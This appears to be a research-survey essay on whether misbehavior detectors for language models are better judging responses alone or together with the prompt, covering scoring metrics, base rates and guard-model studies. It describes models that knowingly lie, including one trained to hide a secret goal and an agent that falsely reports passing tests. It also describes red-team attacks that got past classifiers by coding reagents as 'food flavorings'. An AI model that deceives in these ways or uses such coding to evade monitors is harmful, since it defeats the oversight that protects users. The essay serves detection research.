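# Conditioning misbehavior detectors on the input rather than judging outputs alone

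## What a misbehavior detector sees and how it is scored

A misbehavior detector is a program that scores a language model's output for signs that the model has done something wrong, such as giving dangerous instructions, lying or making up a fact. Companies that run language models use detectors to block responses or send them to a human reviewer, and researchers use them to estimate how often a model misbehaves. Some detectors score the response by itself. Others also take in the prompt, meaning everything the model was given before it began to write: the user's message, earlier turns of the conversation, the developer's instructions, and any files or tool output.

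Suppose a programmer asks an AI coding agent whether the new version of a program works, and the agent replies, "Yes, it passed every test." The reply is honest if the test log earlier in the conversation lists forty passes and no failures, but it is a lie if the log lists three failures. An output-only detector, which scores a response without seeing the prompt, has to give the reply the same score in both cases. An input-conditioned detector, whose score also depends on the prompt or conversation before the response, can check the reply against the log.

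### Three kinds of misbehavior

Harmful content is the easiest of the three to recognize from the response. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes prompt harmfulness from interaction safety. Prompt harmfulness is whether the prompt requests something harmful, which is settled before any model answers. Interaction safety is whether the response goes along with the request. In the paper's example, two models get the same prompt from a user who wants to get into a neighbor's Wi-Fi without the password. One declines and offers a safe alternative. The other misbehaves by starting to list steps.

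A list of steps for breaking into a network is harmful whatever came before it, so in cases like this the response text is usually, but not always, enough to determine the label. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes attackers who got a model to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings". A response in that code can look innocent until someone reads it with the prompt that set up the code.

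Fabrication, which most of the literature calls hallucination, is fluent content that is false or unsupported. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, treat it as a joint property of the input, the output, the available evidence, and the unit being judged, which may be a claim, a span of text, or an entire response. They also distinguish faithfulness to a supplied source from factuality, which is agreement with the world. For example, a summary of a newspaper article is unfaithful if it adds a true fact that the article never mentions, but faithful if it repeats the article's mistake.

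For question answering, *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) labels an answer as hallucinated unless it agrees in meaning with a truthful answer to the question, so the label depends on both the question and the answer. "In 1912" is correct if the question was when the Titanic sank and wrong if it was when the First World War began. A checker with an encyclopedia could label a full sentence such as "The Titanic sank in 1912" without the prompt, because the sentence includes the event being asked about. The label doesn't depend on what the model believed, so a wrong date counts as hallucinated even if the model "knew" the right one.

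Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to give someone else a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. This excludes honest mistakes, hallucinations, and known falsehoods that the model utters without deceptive intent. To label an example, a researcher therefore has to make claims about the model's beliefs and goals, and Smith and his co-authors suspect that for current models, questions about these may sometimes have no definite answer. Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, use a more behavioral definition, counting a response as deceptive when it systematically misleads in service of some objective other than informing the user truthfully. They have a second model apply this definition by reading the question, the written reasoning and the answer.

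Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, set intent aside and aim at knowing falsehoods, statements that the model itself believes to be false. They accept three kinds of evidence for belief:

- the context contains clear evidence for the opposite, as the test log does;
- the model states the opposite once the researchers remove some pressure or incentive from the prompt;
- the model's training required it to absorb the opposite.

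If the context is enough, they call the falsehood contextual, and otherwise introspective. The reply about the tests is contextual. "I have no hidden goal" is introspective: it is true from an ordinary model and a lie from one that researchers have trained to pursue a secret goal, and the two transcripts can match word for word. No detector that reads only text can separate those two, however much of the conversation it gets. (An odd consequence of the definition is that a knowing falsehood can be true, if the model is mistaken in thinking it false.)

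### What the detector reads

A detector that reads only the prompt must make its judgment before there is a response. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents one such detector, a guard model, which is a language model trained to label prompts or responses as safe or harmful. It sorts each user request into safe and unsafe categories. This kind of classifier labels the request, whereas a prompt-only predictor, as the term is used here, estimates the risk that a particular model will respond badly. For the Wi-Fi question, a good request classifier should output "harmful", while a good predictor for a model that always refuses should output a risk close to zero.

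Cunningham and colleagues use the term "exchange classification" for reading the prompt and response together. Their classifier scores the prompt, then re-scores the conversation after each batch of response tokens (words or pieces of words). It replaced a system in which one classifier read the prompt and another read the response, so neither could check the response against the prompt.

The remaining option is to look inside the model. As a language model processes text it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at every token and every layer. A probe is a small classifier trained on these. The simplest kind computes

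probability of misbehavior = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations at one token, w and b are weights learned from labeled examples, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

The information available to a probe depends on which tokens it reads. A probe at the last token of the prompt is a prompt-only predictor, because there is no response yet. A probe at the response tokens draws on both the prompt and the response, because the model computes the activations at each response token from the prompt and all the response tokens before it, as Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026) explain in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition*. Hollinsworth and colleagues add a follow-up question at the end of the conversation, such as "Did you respond truthfully?", and a prewritten "Yes." from the model, then read activations from that exchange.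 Activations are also the only input on this list that might carry information about what the model believes, which is why they attract researchers who want to catch introspective falsehoods.

The usual sorting of hallucination detectors by access also doesn't show whether a detector takes the prompt into account. Li and colleagues distinguish between black-box methods, which use generated text, gray-box methods, which use the probabilities that the model assigned to its tokens, and white-box methods, which use activations or other internal signals. Token probabilities and activations both depend on the prompt. Some black-box methods send the same prompt several times and measure how much the responses disagree. If such a method reduces this disagreement to one number per prompt, it gives every response to that prompt the same score.

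### Two meanings of "using the input"

The prompt can help a detector understand the response. The test log shows whether "it passed every test" is true, the question shows what "in 1912" refers to, and the attacker's instructions show what "food flavoring" means. Without this context, some responses have no correct label.

The prompt can also serve as evidence about risk. Suppose the programmer wrote, "I need this to pass today or we lose the client", and suppose that models lie more often about test results when prompts apply such pressure. A detector could then raise its score for any reply to that message, regardless of what the reply says. This is sensible because the base rate (the share of responses to a given kind of prompt that are misbehavior) is higher for such prompts, but it can also lead the detector to flag an honest answer because of the prompt that preceded it.

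One network can both estimate risk from the prompt and judge the response, and its score does not show how much each contributed. Comparing two responses to the same prompt reveals the difference. A risk estimate based on the prompt alone is the same for both, so only a detector that judges the responses can identify the bad one.

### How to score a detector

Most detectors give each response a score and flag those that score at or above a threshold, which whoever runs the detector picks. Suppose a detector set to some threshold has checked 1,000 responses, 20 of which are misbehavior.

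| | Misbehavior | Good | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| All | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of misbehavior that the detector flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of good responses that it flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for misbehavior monitors, uses the term miss rate for the share of misbehavior that the detector doesn't flag, here 20%, and false alarm rate for the false positive rate. Lowering the threshold usually raises both the true positive rate and the false positive rate, and never reduces either. Precision is the share of flags that are right, here only 16 of 65, or about 25%, even though the detector flags just 5% of good responses.

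Accuracy, the share of all 1,000 responses classified correctly, is 94.7%, but a detector that never flags anything would score 98%. Accuracy can also rise while precision falls. On a test set with 500 bad and 500 good responses, the same two rates give 400 correct flags and 25 false ones, so precision is 94% and accuracy is 87.5%. With the realistic mix, accuracy is seven points higher, but precision drops to about 25%.

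Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, give the general relation. With base rate π, true positive rate TPR and false positive rate FPR,

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

A detector's precision depends on the base rate of bad responses, and overlooking this is called the base-rate fallacy. The detector in the table would have a precision of 58% at a base rate of 8%, which *PreAct-Bench* (2026) adopts as realistic for its own monitoring task. If one response in a thousand were bad, its precision would be under 2%.

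All of these figures are computed at a single threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad response scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting as half. Random scoring gives an expected AUROC of 0.5. If a detector gives two bad responses scores of 0.9 and 0.3 and three good ones scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the bad response scores higher in four of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67.

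AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. A common way to compute it is to average the precision at each bad response in the ranking. In the example, precision is 1 out of 1 at the first bad response and 2 out of 4 at the second, so the average is 0.75. Replacing each good response with ten copies makes misbehavior rarer. AUROC stays at 0.67 because the proportion of correctly ordered pairs hasn't changed, but AUPRC falls to 0.55 because twenty good responses now rank above the second bad one. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) show in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that a detector that guesses has an AUPRC equal to the base rate, so chance is 0.02 for the responses in the table.

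AUROC makes a detector of rare misbehavior look better than it is, for two reasons. It does not change with the base rate, so it doesn't measure how many alarms are false. It also gives credit for performance at thresholds that produce too many false alarms to be usable. A detector that scores every bad response above 90% of the good ones but below the other 10% has an AUROC of 0.90, yet it catches nothing at any false positive rate under 10%. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) raises the same concern about probes that monitor AI agents.

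Mishra and colleagues give AUPRC more weight than AUROC because harmful responses are rare in their data. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, respond to such arguments that AUROC is not misleading, because it correctly measures ranking and was never meant to show whether a model is useful. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, prove that AUPRC puts extra weight on errors among the highest scores, and that when base rates differ enough between groups, it favors improvements in the group where positives are common. A developer who picks detectors by AUPRC may therefore get one that has improved on risky prompts but not on ordinary ones. It is safest to report AUROC as a measure of ranking, along with precision at a stated threshold and base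 rate.

Both areas depend only on the order of the scores, not their size. Calibration concerns their size. Among responses that a detector scores at 0.3, about 30% should turn out to be misbehavior. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every probability by 100 makes the probabilities meaningless without changing AUROC. Conversely, a detector that gives 0.02 to each of the 1,000 responses in the table is perfectly calibrated on them but cannot tell any two apart. Calibration matters most when someone chooses a threshold by weighing false alarms against missed misbehavior. If the probabilities are right, a threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine false alarms for each true one; if they are wrong, it does not correspond to that tradeoff. Probabilities that are right on average can still be wrong for particular kinds of prompt.

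Because the prompt alone can predict misbehavior, an AUROC also depends on which responses it compares. Pooled AUROC compares bad responses with good ones across the whole test set, whatever their prompts. Within-prompt AUROC compares a bad response only with good responses to the same prompt, so it can be computed only for prompts that have produced both. Sharma and colleagues report both figures for hallucination detectors. They note that a detector can score well on pooled AUROC by picking out the questions that models tend to get wrong, but one that gives every response to a question the same score gets exactly 0.5 within prompts, however high its pooled AUROC.

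## How the prompt changes the probability of misbehavior

Bayes' rule splits the probability of misbehavior into a part that depends on the prompt alone and a part that the response adds. Write x for the prompt and y for the response. Before the model answers, there is some probability P(bad | x) that its response will be misbehavior. Once the response exists,

P(bad | x, y) = P(bad | x) × P(y | x, bad) / P(y | x).

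The same formula with "good" in place of "bad" gives the probability that the response is fine. Dividing one by the other gives the odds of misbehavior and cancels P(y | x). Taking logarithms then turns the product into a sum:

log-odds of bad given x and y = log-odds of bad given x + log [P(y | x, bad) / P(y | x, good)].

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, the probability that the model would write this response to this prompt if it was misbehaving, divided by the probability that it would if it wasn't. In *Weight of Evidence*, the statistician I. J. Good calls the logarithm of this ratio the weight of evidence and summarizes the rule as "initial log-odds plus weight of evidence = final log-odds". Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys gave the odds form of the rule in a 1921 paper, and Alan Turing applied it to codebreaking in 1941.

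*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) calls P(bad | x) the elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled response to query x shows a given behavior. It depends on both the model and the prompt, and it is often small but not zero. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), sampling each query repeatedly produced harmful outputs for significantly more queries than sampling each one once.

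The base rate of misbehavior is the elicitation probability averaged over prompts. The 8% figure in *PreAct-Bench*, however, is the share of user queries that are malicious, which the paper acknowledges is only a proxy for how often models misbehave. If a model complied with one malicious query in ten and never misbehaved otherwise, its base rate would be 0.8%.

The prompt affects both terms of the sum. In the first it is evidence about risk, and in the second it helps determine what the response means. If the prompt contains a test log with no failures, the response "it passed every test" can't be a lie, so the likelihood ratio is zero. If the log shows three failures, an honest agent would never write that response, so the ratio is infinite and how often the agent lies in general no longer matters.

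### What a detector loses without the prompt

Since an output-only detector gives every copy of a response the same score, the best it can do is average over the prompts that could have produced that response:

P(bad | y) = sum over x of P(x | y) × P(bad | x, y).

The weight P(x | y) is the share of occurrences of y that came from prompt x. Suppose the reply "it passed every test" follows a clean log nine times out of ten and a log with a failed test the other time. The ideal output-only score for that reply is then a 10% probability of lying, even though the log in each prompt shows with certainty whether the reply is a lie.

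That score is also perfectly calibrated. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) warns against reading calibrated scores as the true probabilities for individual cases. Its example is a cancer test that assigns a 60% risk to a group in which exactly 60% have cancer. Everyone in one half of the group could have cancer, and only 20% in the other half. The paper calls the resulting error the grouping loss. For squared error, it is the variance of the true probabilities among cases that share a score.

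*Is the learner or the summary the limit?* (2026), a physics paper on reconstructing cosmic-ray showers, gives a condition for when discarding information leaves the lowest achievable squared error unchanged. Dropping the prompt meets this condition if and only if P(bad | x, y) = P(bad | y) for all prompts x and responses y, except a set with probability zero. This means the label is independent of the prompt given the response. Otherwise, the error rises by the mean squared change that the prompt would make to the best prediction. In the test-log example, the prompt moves the prediction from 0.1 to 0 in 90% of cases and to 1 in the other 10%, so dropping it raises the error from zero to 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09.

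(For the introspective falsehoods that Hollinsworth and colleagues describe, some error remains even with the prompt.)

If a policy forbids giving steps for breaking into a network in any context, the response alone determines the label, and an ideal reader of the response would learn nothing more about the label from the prompt. A real detector reduces the response to a score, which may be too low when the phrasing is unusual or too high when the response contains an innocent technical word. Two responses with the same score can therefore have different probabilities of violating the policy, and the prompt can help to tell them apart. The prompt compensates for the detector's errors, so it helps less as the detector gets better at reading responses.

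*The requirement of total evidence* (Schurz, 2025) describes the same structure in hiring. A factory needs someone strong. Men are stronger on average, so an applicant's sex carries some information about how well they would do the job. An accurate strength test "screens off" sex, meaning that sex adds no information once the test result is known. If the test is poor, sex remains informative.

### One alarm, two kinds of prompt

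Suppose a model writes 10,000 responses. 9,000 answer low-risk prompts, and 1% of those are bad. The other 1,000 answer high-risk prompts, and 30% of those are bad. For both kinds of prompt, an output-only detector raises an alarm on 80% of bad responses and 5% of good ones. The table gives expected counts, so some end in .5.

| | Low-risk prompts | High-risk prompts | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
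| Bad responses | 90 | 300 | 390 |
| Alarm, bad | 72 | 240 | 312 |
| Alarm, good | 445.5 | 35 | 480.5 |
| **Chance of bad after an alarm** | **14%** | **87%** | **39%** |
| No alarm, bad | 18 | 60 | 78 |
| No alarm, good | 8,464.5 | 665 | 9,129.5 |
| **Chance of bad without an alarm** | **0.2%** | **8.3%** | **0.8%** |

The pooled figure of 39% is correct on average but far off for both kinds of prompt. A reviewer who relied on it would be too suspicious of most flagged responses and not nearly suspicious enough of the rest. The absence of a flag is also much less reassuring after a high-risk prompt, where one unflagged response in twelve is bad.

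An alarm has a likelihood ratio of 0.80 / 0.05 = 16 in both strata, so it raises the odds of misbehavior from 1:99 to 16:99 for low-risk prompts and from 3:7 to 48:7 for high-risk ones. The whole gap between the resulting probabilities, 14% and 87%, therefore comes from the difference in odds before the model wrote anything. Going from a low-risk to a high-risk prompt multiplies the odds by about 42, while going from no alarm to an alarm multiplies them by 76, so in this example the kind of prompt is nearly as informative as the detector. Among flagged responses, knowing the stratum cuts the expected squared error of the best prediction from 0.24 to 0.12.

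Whether conditioning on the prompt changes any decision depends on the operator's threshold for review. If the threshold is a 10% chance of misbehavior, every alarm goes to a reviewer with or without the prompt. If it is 50%, an operator using the pooled figure of 39% reviews no alarms, not even the 275 flagged responses to high-risk prompts, 240 of which are bad. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) finds more generally that averaging over unlike cases is most likely to cause bad decisions when the average is close to the decision threshold.

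Differences in base rate between deployments have the same effect as differences between prompts. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests tools that look for fabricated references in academic papers. If 2% of references are fabricated, only 4.0% of the flags raised by GPT-5.1, an older OpenAI model, are correct. These figures imply that a flag has a likelihood ratio of about 2. It doubles the odds that a reference is fabricated, which is of little use when those odds start at 1:49.

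*HALLMARK* also reports that the ranking of the tools stays the same at every base rate, whereas *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for content moderators, finds that the preferred model changes with how common harmful content is. Both findings are correct because the two papers rank by different measures. At any given base rate, precision depends only on the ratio of the true positive rate to the false positive rate, so a change in the base rate changes every tool's precision but not their order. *Safety-Flag* adds up penalties for misses and false alarms, and misses make up more of the total when harmful content is more common. The same model is therefore unlikely to have the lowest total for both low-risk and high-risk prompts.

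### Three roles for a covariate

In the example the prompt affected only the base rate. It can also affect the detector's scores, and medical statisticians have worked out how to tell these effects apart. *Accommodating covariates in receiver operating characteristic analysis* (Janes, Longton and Pepe, 2009) describes three roles that a covariate can play in diagnostic testing. A covariate is a fact about each patient other than the test result, such as age or the clinic where the test took place. For a misbehavior detector, the test result is the score, the sick and healthy patients are the bad and good responses, and the covariate is the kind of prompt.

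**The prompt can shift the scores of good responses.** Harmless answers to chemistry questions may score higher than harmless answers about cooking just because they name more chemicals, much as one medical center's equipment may give higher readings for everyone. Pooling the data then makes the test look either better or worse than it is. In a simulation by Janes and her colleagues, a test was equally accurate at two centers, but healthy patients had higher readings at one of them. When that center also had a higher share of sick patients (83% against 36%), pooling made the test look too good. When half the patients at each center were sick, pooling made it look worse than it was at either center.

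The remedy is to compare each response only with good responses to the same kind of prompt. This means setting a separate threshold for each kind of prompt so that the false positive rates match. The covariate-adjusted ROC curve summarizes performance under these thresholds.

**The prompt can change how separable good and bad responses are.** A false statement about a test log may be easy to catch, while one about a long legal contract is hard, just as mild disease is harder to detect than severe disease. This can happen even if the good responses to both kinds of prompt have the same spread of scores. Adjusting thresholds can't fix it, because the detector is less accurate on one kind of prompt. Janes and her co-authors model the ROC curve as a function of the covariate. For a detector, that means reporting accuracy separately for each kind of prompt and improving the detector where it is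 weak. Such differences can be hard to establish. When they applied the method to a hearing test for infants, the test seemed more accurate in older children, but the effect wasn't statistically significant in a dataset of about 5,000 ears.

**It can predict the label.** Age is a risk factor for many diseases before any test, and the high-risk prompts in the example work the same way. Here the remedy is to combine the two sources of evidence. The best combination is the probability of disease given both the test result and the covariate, which for a detector is the probability of misbehavior given the score and the kind of prompt. Janes and her co-authors estimate it by logistic regression:

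P(bad) = σ(β₀ + β₁ × score + β₂ × prompt + β₃ × score × prompt).

The β₂ term raises or lowers the log-odds of misbehavior depending on the prompt, and the β₃ term lets the same score have a larger effect after some prompts than others. Comparing AUROCs shows how much the alarm adds to what the prompt already reveals. In the two-strata example, the kind of prompt alone has a pooled AUROC of 0.848, so a detector with that figure might not be using the responses at all. The alarm alone reaches 0.875, and the two together reach 0.955. Within each stratum, the combination still scores only 0.875, because knowing the stratum doesn't help to rank the responses in it.

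A prompt can change both a detector's scores and the probability of misbehavior, and confusing these effects can move a threshold in the wrong direction. If chemistry prompts raise the scores of good responses, keeping false positive rates equal across prompt categories requires a higher threshold for chemistry. If chemistry prompts lead to bad responses more often, that is a reason to set a lower one. Both may be true, and a high average score on chemistry responses doesn't distinguish between them. Telling them apart requires labeling a sample of responses from each category, then comparing the scores of the good responses, the AUROC within each category, and the share of responses that are bad.

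### The arguments in principle

The argument for giving a detector the prompt is that an ideal detector could always ignore it. *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning* (2020) includes a proof that, for any loss function, the best prediction from processed or reduced information is never better than the best prediction from the original. Schurz works through a related theorem, due to Good, with an example about an umbrella. The chance of rain is 20%. Carrying an umbrella is worth 3 if it rains and −1 if it doesn't, and leaving it at home is worth 0. On average the umbrella is worth −0.2, so it stays at home. A falling barometer raises the chance of rain to 95% and the value of the umbrella to 2.8. Someone who checks the barometer therefore does better on the days when it falls, and on all other days does what they would have done anyway. The proof works for any payoffs, as long as looking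 is free. (For a detector it isn't quite free, since an agent's prompt can run to many times the length of its reply.)

The theorem also assumes that the probabilities are correct and that whoever acts picks the best action for each new piece of evidence. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (Iqbal and Rainforth, 2026) studies fixed decision rules instead, such as a prediction model that has been trained and then frozen, and proves that more information can make such a rule perform worse. When a rule acts on the correct probabilities, extra information never hurts if and only if the rule's expected loss is a concave function of those probabilities, which means that spreading them out never raises the average loss. A learned rule may not meet this condition, although the best rule always does.

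A detector can go wrong when base rates change after training. Suppose retraining the model cuts misbehavior on high-risk prompts from 30% to 3%, but the detector still uses the 30% figure. When it raises an alarm on one of those prompts, it puts the probability of misbehavior at 87%, when the true figure is now 33%. If the operator intervenes whenever the reported probability is above 50%, each thousand high-risk prompts lead to 24 correct interventions and about 49 mistaken ones. A detector that doesn't use the prompt would report 39% and trigger no interventions. If a false alarm is as harmful as a miss, the operator would now be better off with the detector that ignores the prompt.

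The output-only detector still relies on a base rate, and its 39% is out of date too, since the true pooled figure has dropped to 16%. Even a language model that nobody trained for the task has what *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) calls an implicit prior, which the paper estimates by averaging the model's predictions over a set of examples. If only the base rate has changed, and bad and good responses look the same as before, an operator can correct the detector's log-odds by subtracting the log-odds of the old base rate and adding those of the new one. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that any error already in the detector's log-odds stays the same size after this correction, though its effect on the probability may grow or shrink. Doubling the odds by mistake turns 1% into about 2%, but 50% into 67%. An operator can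 update an explicit base rate for each kind of prompt more easily than one that a network has absorbed in training, along with whatever shortcuts it has learned.

Another objection is that using the prompt prejudges users, even when the probabilities are right. Suppose the operator in the original example holds back every response with more than a 5% chance of being bad. With the prompt, this rule holds back all 700 good responses to high-risk prompts, including those that set off no alarm, but only one in twenty good responses to low-risk prompts. Without the prompt, it holds back one in twenty good responses in both groups. A novelist with a question about poisons would lose a good answer because the model tends to answer such questions badly. Courts face a similar choice. Good notes that juries are supposed to disregard previous convictions, though he suspects that they consider the ones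 they know about.

OpenAI argues for judging what the model writes instead of what the user seems to intend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes two prompts that ask for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge. OpenAI's o3 model, trained to decide whether to refuse based on the request, fully answered the neutrally worded prompt and refused the one that sounded more sinister. OpenAI instead trained a model on the product of two scores, one for how helpful a response is and one for how well it follows the safety policy. In a controlled comparison, this made responses to ambiguous requests safer and left safety on other requests about the same.

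But this doesn't support output-only detection, because the models that assign both scores read the prompt as well as the response. Under the policy, the model must also refuse a user who announces a plan to blow up a building, even if the information requested would otherwise be allowed. Yuan and colleagues changed the question from whether the request looks bad to whether the response would materially help someone do harm, and the prompt can still help answer the new question.

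Schurz reaches a similar view about hiring. He counts as unfair every pair of candidates in which the less competent one is preferred, and misranked pairs of this kind are also what lower a detector's AUROC. Choosing at random usually produces more such pairs than using sex as a clue, so he concludes that the solution is to gather better direct evidence, not to suppress indirect evidence. For a detector, that means getting better at judging the response. By this reasoning, the detector should always have the test log, because it is direct evidence about whether the reply is true. Only the use of the prompt as a sign of risk raises the fairness problem, and that use matters less as the detector improves. But Schurz adds up errors over all candidates, and the novelist's complaint is that the errors fall mostly on people who ask certain kinds of questions.

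The last objection is that the user, who may be an attacker, writes much of the prompt. An ideal detector would account for the fact that attackers also write claims such as "I am an authorized security tester." A trained detector learns about attackers only from its training data. If honest testers made that claim far more often than attackers in that data, the detector will have learned to lower its score when the claim appears, and attackers can then copy the wording. An output-only detector doesn't receive the claim, but attackers can still mislead it through the model's output. In one case, they got a model to write "food flavorings" in place of chemical reagents, and an output-only detector would lack the prompt that reveals this code.

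## Detecting harmful content from the prompt, the response or both

The first widely used filters for harmful text judged it without seeing a prompt. Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit, scores a piece of text for toxicity, threats, insults and five other qualities. OpenAI's Moderation API similarly scores a text by harm category and flags it if any score passes a threshold. In *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) instead had annotators label each question and its answer as a pair. Guard models such as Llama Guard and WildGuard then made classifying the prompt and classifying the response separate tasks, and they read both texts when they label the response. Perspective API, the best-known of the older filters, will end service on December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective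 API*, treat the closure as a loss of measurement infrastructure.

### How often context changes the label

Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, asked whether a filter for online comments needs access to what a comment replies to. They had two groups of annotators label the same 250 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. One group saw each comment alone, and the other also saw the previous comment and the discussion's title. The two groups disagreed on 13 comments (5.2%). The group with context labeled nine of these toxic, and the group without it labeled the other four toxic.

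That is a small share of all comments but a large share of the toxic ones. The annotators with context called 16 comments toxic, so nine of those 16 had looked harmless to the other group. (Some of the disagreement is probably noise, since each group gave only three judgments per comment.)

The same researchers then trained classifiers with and without the previous comment and found no evidence that it helped. Only 210 of the 20,000 comments in the new dataset were toxic, so the classifiers had little to learn from. A follow-up, *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021), attributes the null result to how rare context-sensitive posts are. It also reports that Perspective made more errors on posts whose labels depended more on context, whether or not Perspective received the previous post. This is probably because Perspective was trained on labels from people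 who had not seen the previous post, so the labels could not teach it to use context.

Larger models can still mistake second-person wording for toxicity. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) had language models label news comments. Among comments that human raters considered non-toxic, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those with four or more second-person words. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10% of the same two groups. Replies deep in a thread address other people more often, so toxicity seemed to rise with depth under the model's labels, although it fell slightly under the human ones. Showing the model the previous comment increased the false rise among replies from 1.29 to 1.59 percentage points per level. However, the human raters had seen each comment alone, so even a model that used the previous comment well would have disagreed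 with their labels more often.

### Labeling the question and the answer together

Ji and colleagues took red-team questions (questions that people write to provoke bad behavior), had a small model, Alpaca-7B, answer each one several times, and hired about 70 annotators to check the question-answer pairs against 14 categories of harm. Annotators judged whether the answer removed the risk in the question, so a question about shoplifting followed by a warning about the legal consequences counts as a safe pair. The larger version of the dataset has 333,963 labels on 99,734 distinct pairs, and 55% of the labels are "unsafe".

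Under the same rule, the prompt can make a reply unsafe even if the reply looks harmless alone. In one example from the instructions, a user makes an antisemitic claim and the model replies, "I agree!" Annotators should mark this unsafe because the reply doesn't rebut the claim. The same reply to a remark about the weather would be fine, so an output-only detector cannot label both correctly. Ji and colleagues don't report how many labels depend on the question. In the smaller version of the dataset, the average answer was 61 words long, which is usually enough to judge the answer alone.

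Judging a response together with its prompt matters even when nobody is attacking the model. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) tested Replika, a companion app, with simulated users in various kinds of distress. It labeled each reply in light of the message before it, because wording that supports someone after a minor disappointment may be harmful to someone in acute danger.

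BeaverTails still strongly influences how researchers rank guard models. It is one of four response benchmarks in *GLiGuard* (2026), which scores prompt classification separately. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), BeaverTails and a related dataset called Safe RLHF make up about two thirds of the text responses. The paper's own guard model leads on those two datasets and trails slightly on three smaller ones, so its best overall text score depends heavily on those two. Scores on BeaverTails have limited meaning today because its answers come from a weak 2023 model. More than half of its labels are also "unsafe", so precision on it is a poor guide to precision where harmful responses are rare.

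### One classifier for the whole exchange

Some outputs can be understood only alongside the prompt that produced them. Cunningham and colleagues tested how much it helps to read the two together by paying people to attack two versions of Anthropic's safeguards against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One version used an input classifier for the prompt and an output-only classifier for the response, while the other used a single exchange classifier that read both together. They set the thresholds so that each version refused 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. This kept either version from performing better simply because it refused more.

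Attackers looked for one strategy that would work on eight dangerous questions. A strategy counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of them, each scoring at least half as high on a grading rubric as an answer from a model without safeguards.

| | Separate classifiers | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Model under protection | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 |
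| Classifier for the prompt | Claude Haiku 3.5 | Claude Haiku 3.5 |
| Classifier for the response | Smaller internal model, no prompt | Claude Haiku 3.5, with prompt |
| Red-team queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Strategies that worked on all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Refusals in real use | 0.073% | 0.038% |
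| Relative computing cost | 100 | 150 |

Anthropic states in its public summary of the work that the exchange classifier cut successful attacks by more than half. That matches the observed rates, but 15 vulnerabilities are too few to show that the true rates differ. The exchange system received 24.5% of the queries. If both systems were equally easy to break, it would have about 3.7 of the 15 vulnerabilities on average, and two or fewer about one time in four. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of its rate to the older system's runs from roughly 0.05 to 2.1, so the exchange classifier could be anywhere from twenty times harder to break than the older system to twice as easy.

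Even that interval is probably too narrow, because it was calculated as if queries were independent, and an attacker who has found one weakness is more likely to find another. The totals also include only users whom the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time, a rule meant to exclude people who were using the program for something else. Since the rule depends on the classifier under test, it may exclude different kinds of users from each total.

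Tests of two later systems that also read the whole exchange, both two-stage cascades, found six more vulnerabilities in 767,000 queries. Together, the three systems that read the whole exchange had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000. A difference at least this large in the same direction would occur by chance a little under 5% of the time. This is better evidence that something improved, but the later tests also used newer classifiers and different bounties, and four of their eight questions were new.

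The difference in classifier size is a more serious problem for the comparison. The exchange system used a larger model to read responses, so it might have done better even without the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which introduced Anthropic's separate classifiers, compared classifiers of five sizes and found that robustness consistently rose with size. The 50% increase in cost also comes from the larger response reader, so it doesn't measure the cost of including the prompt.

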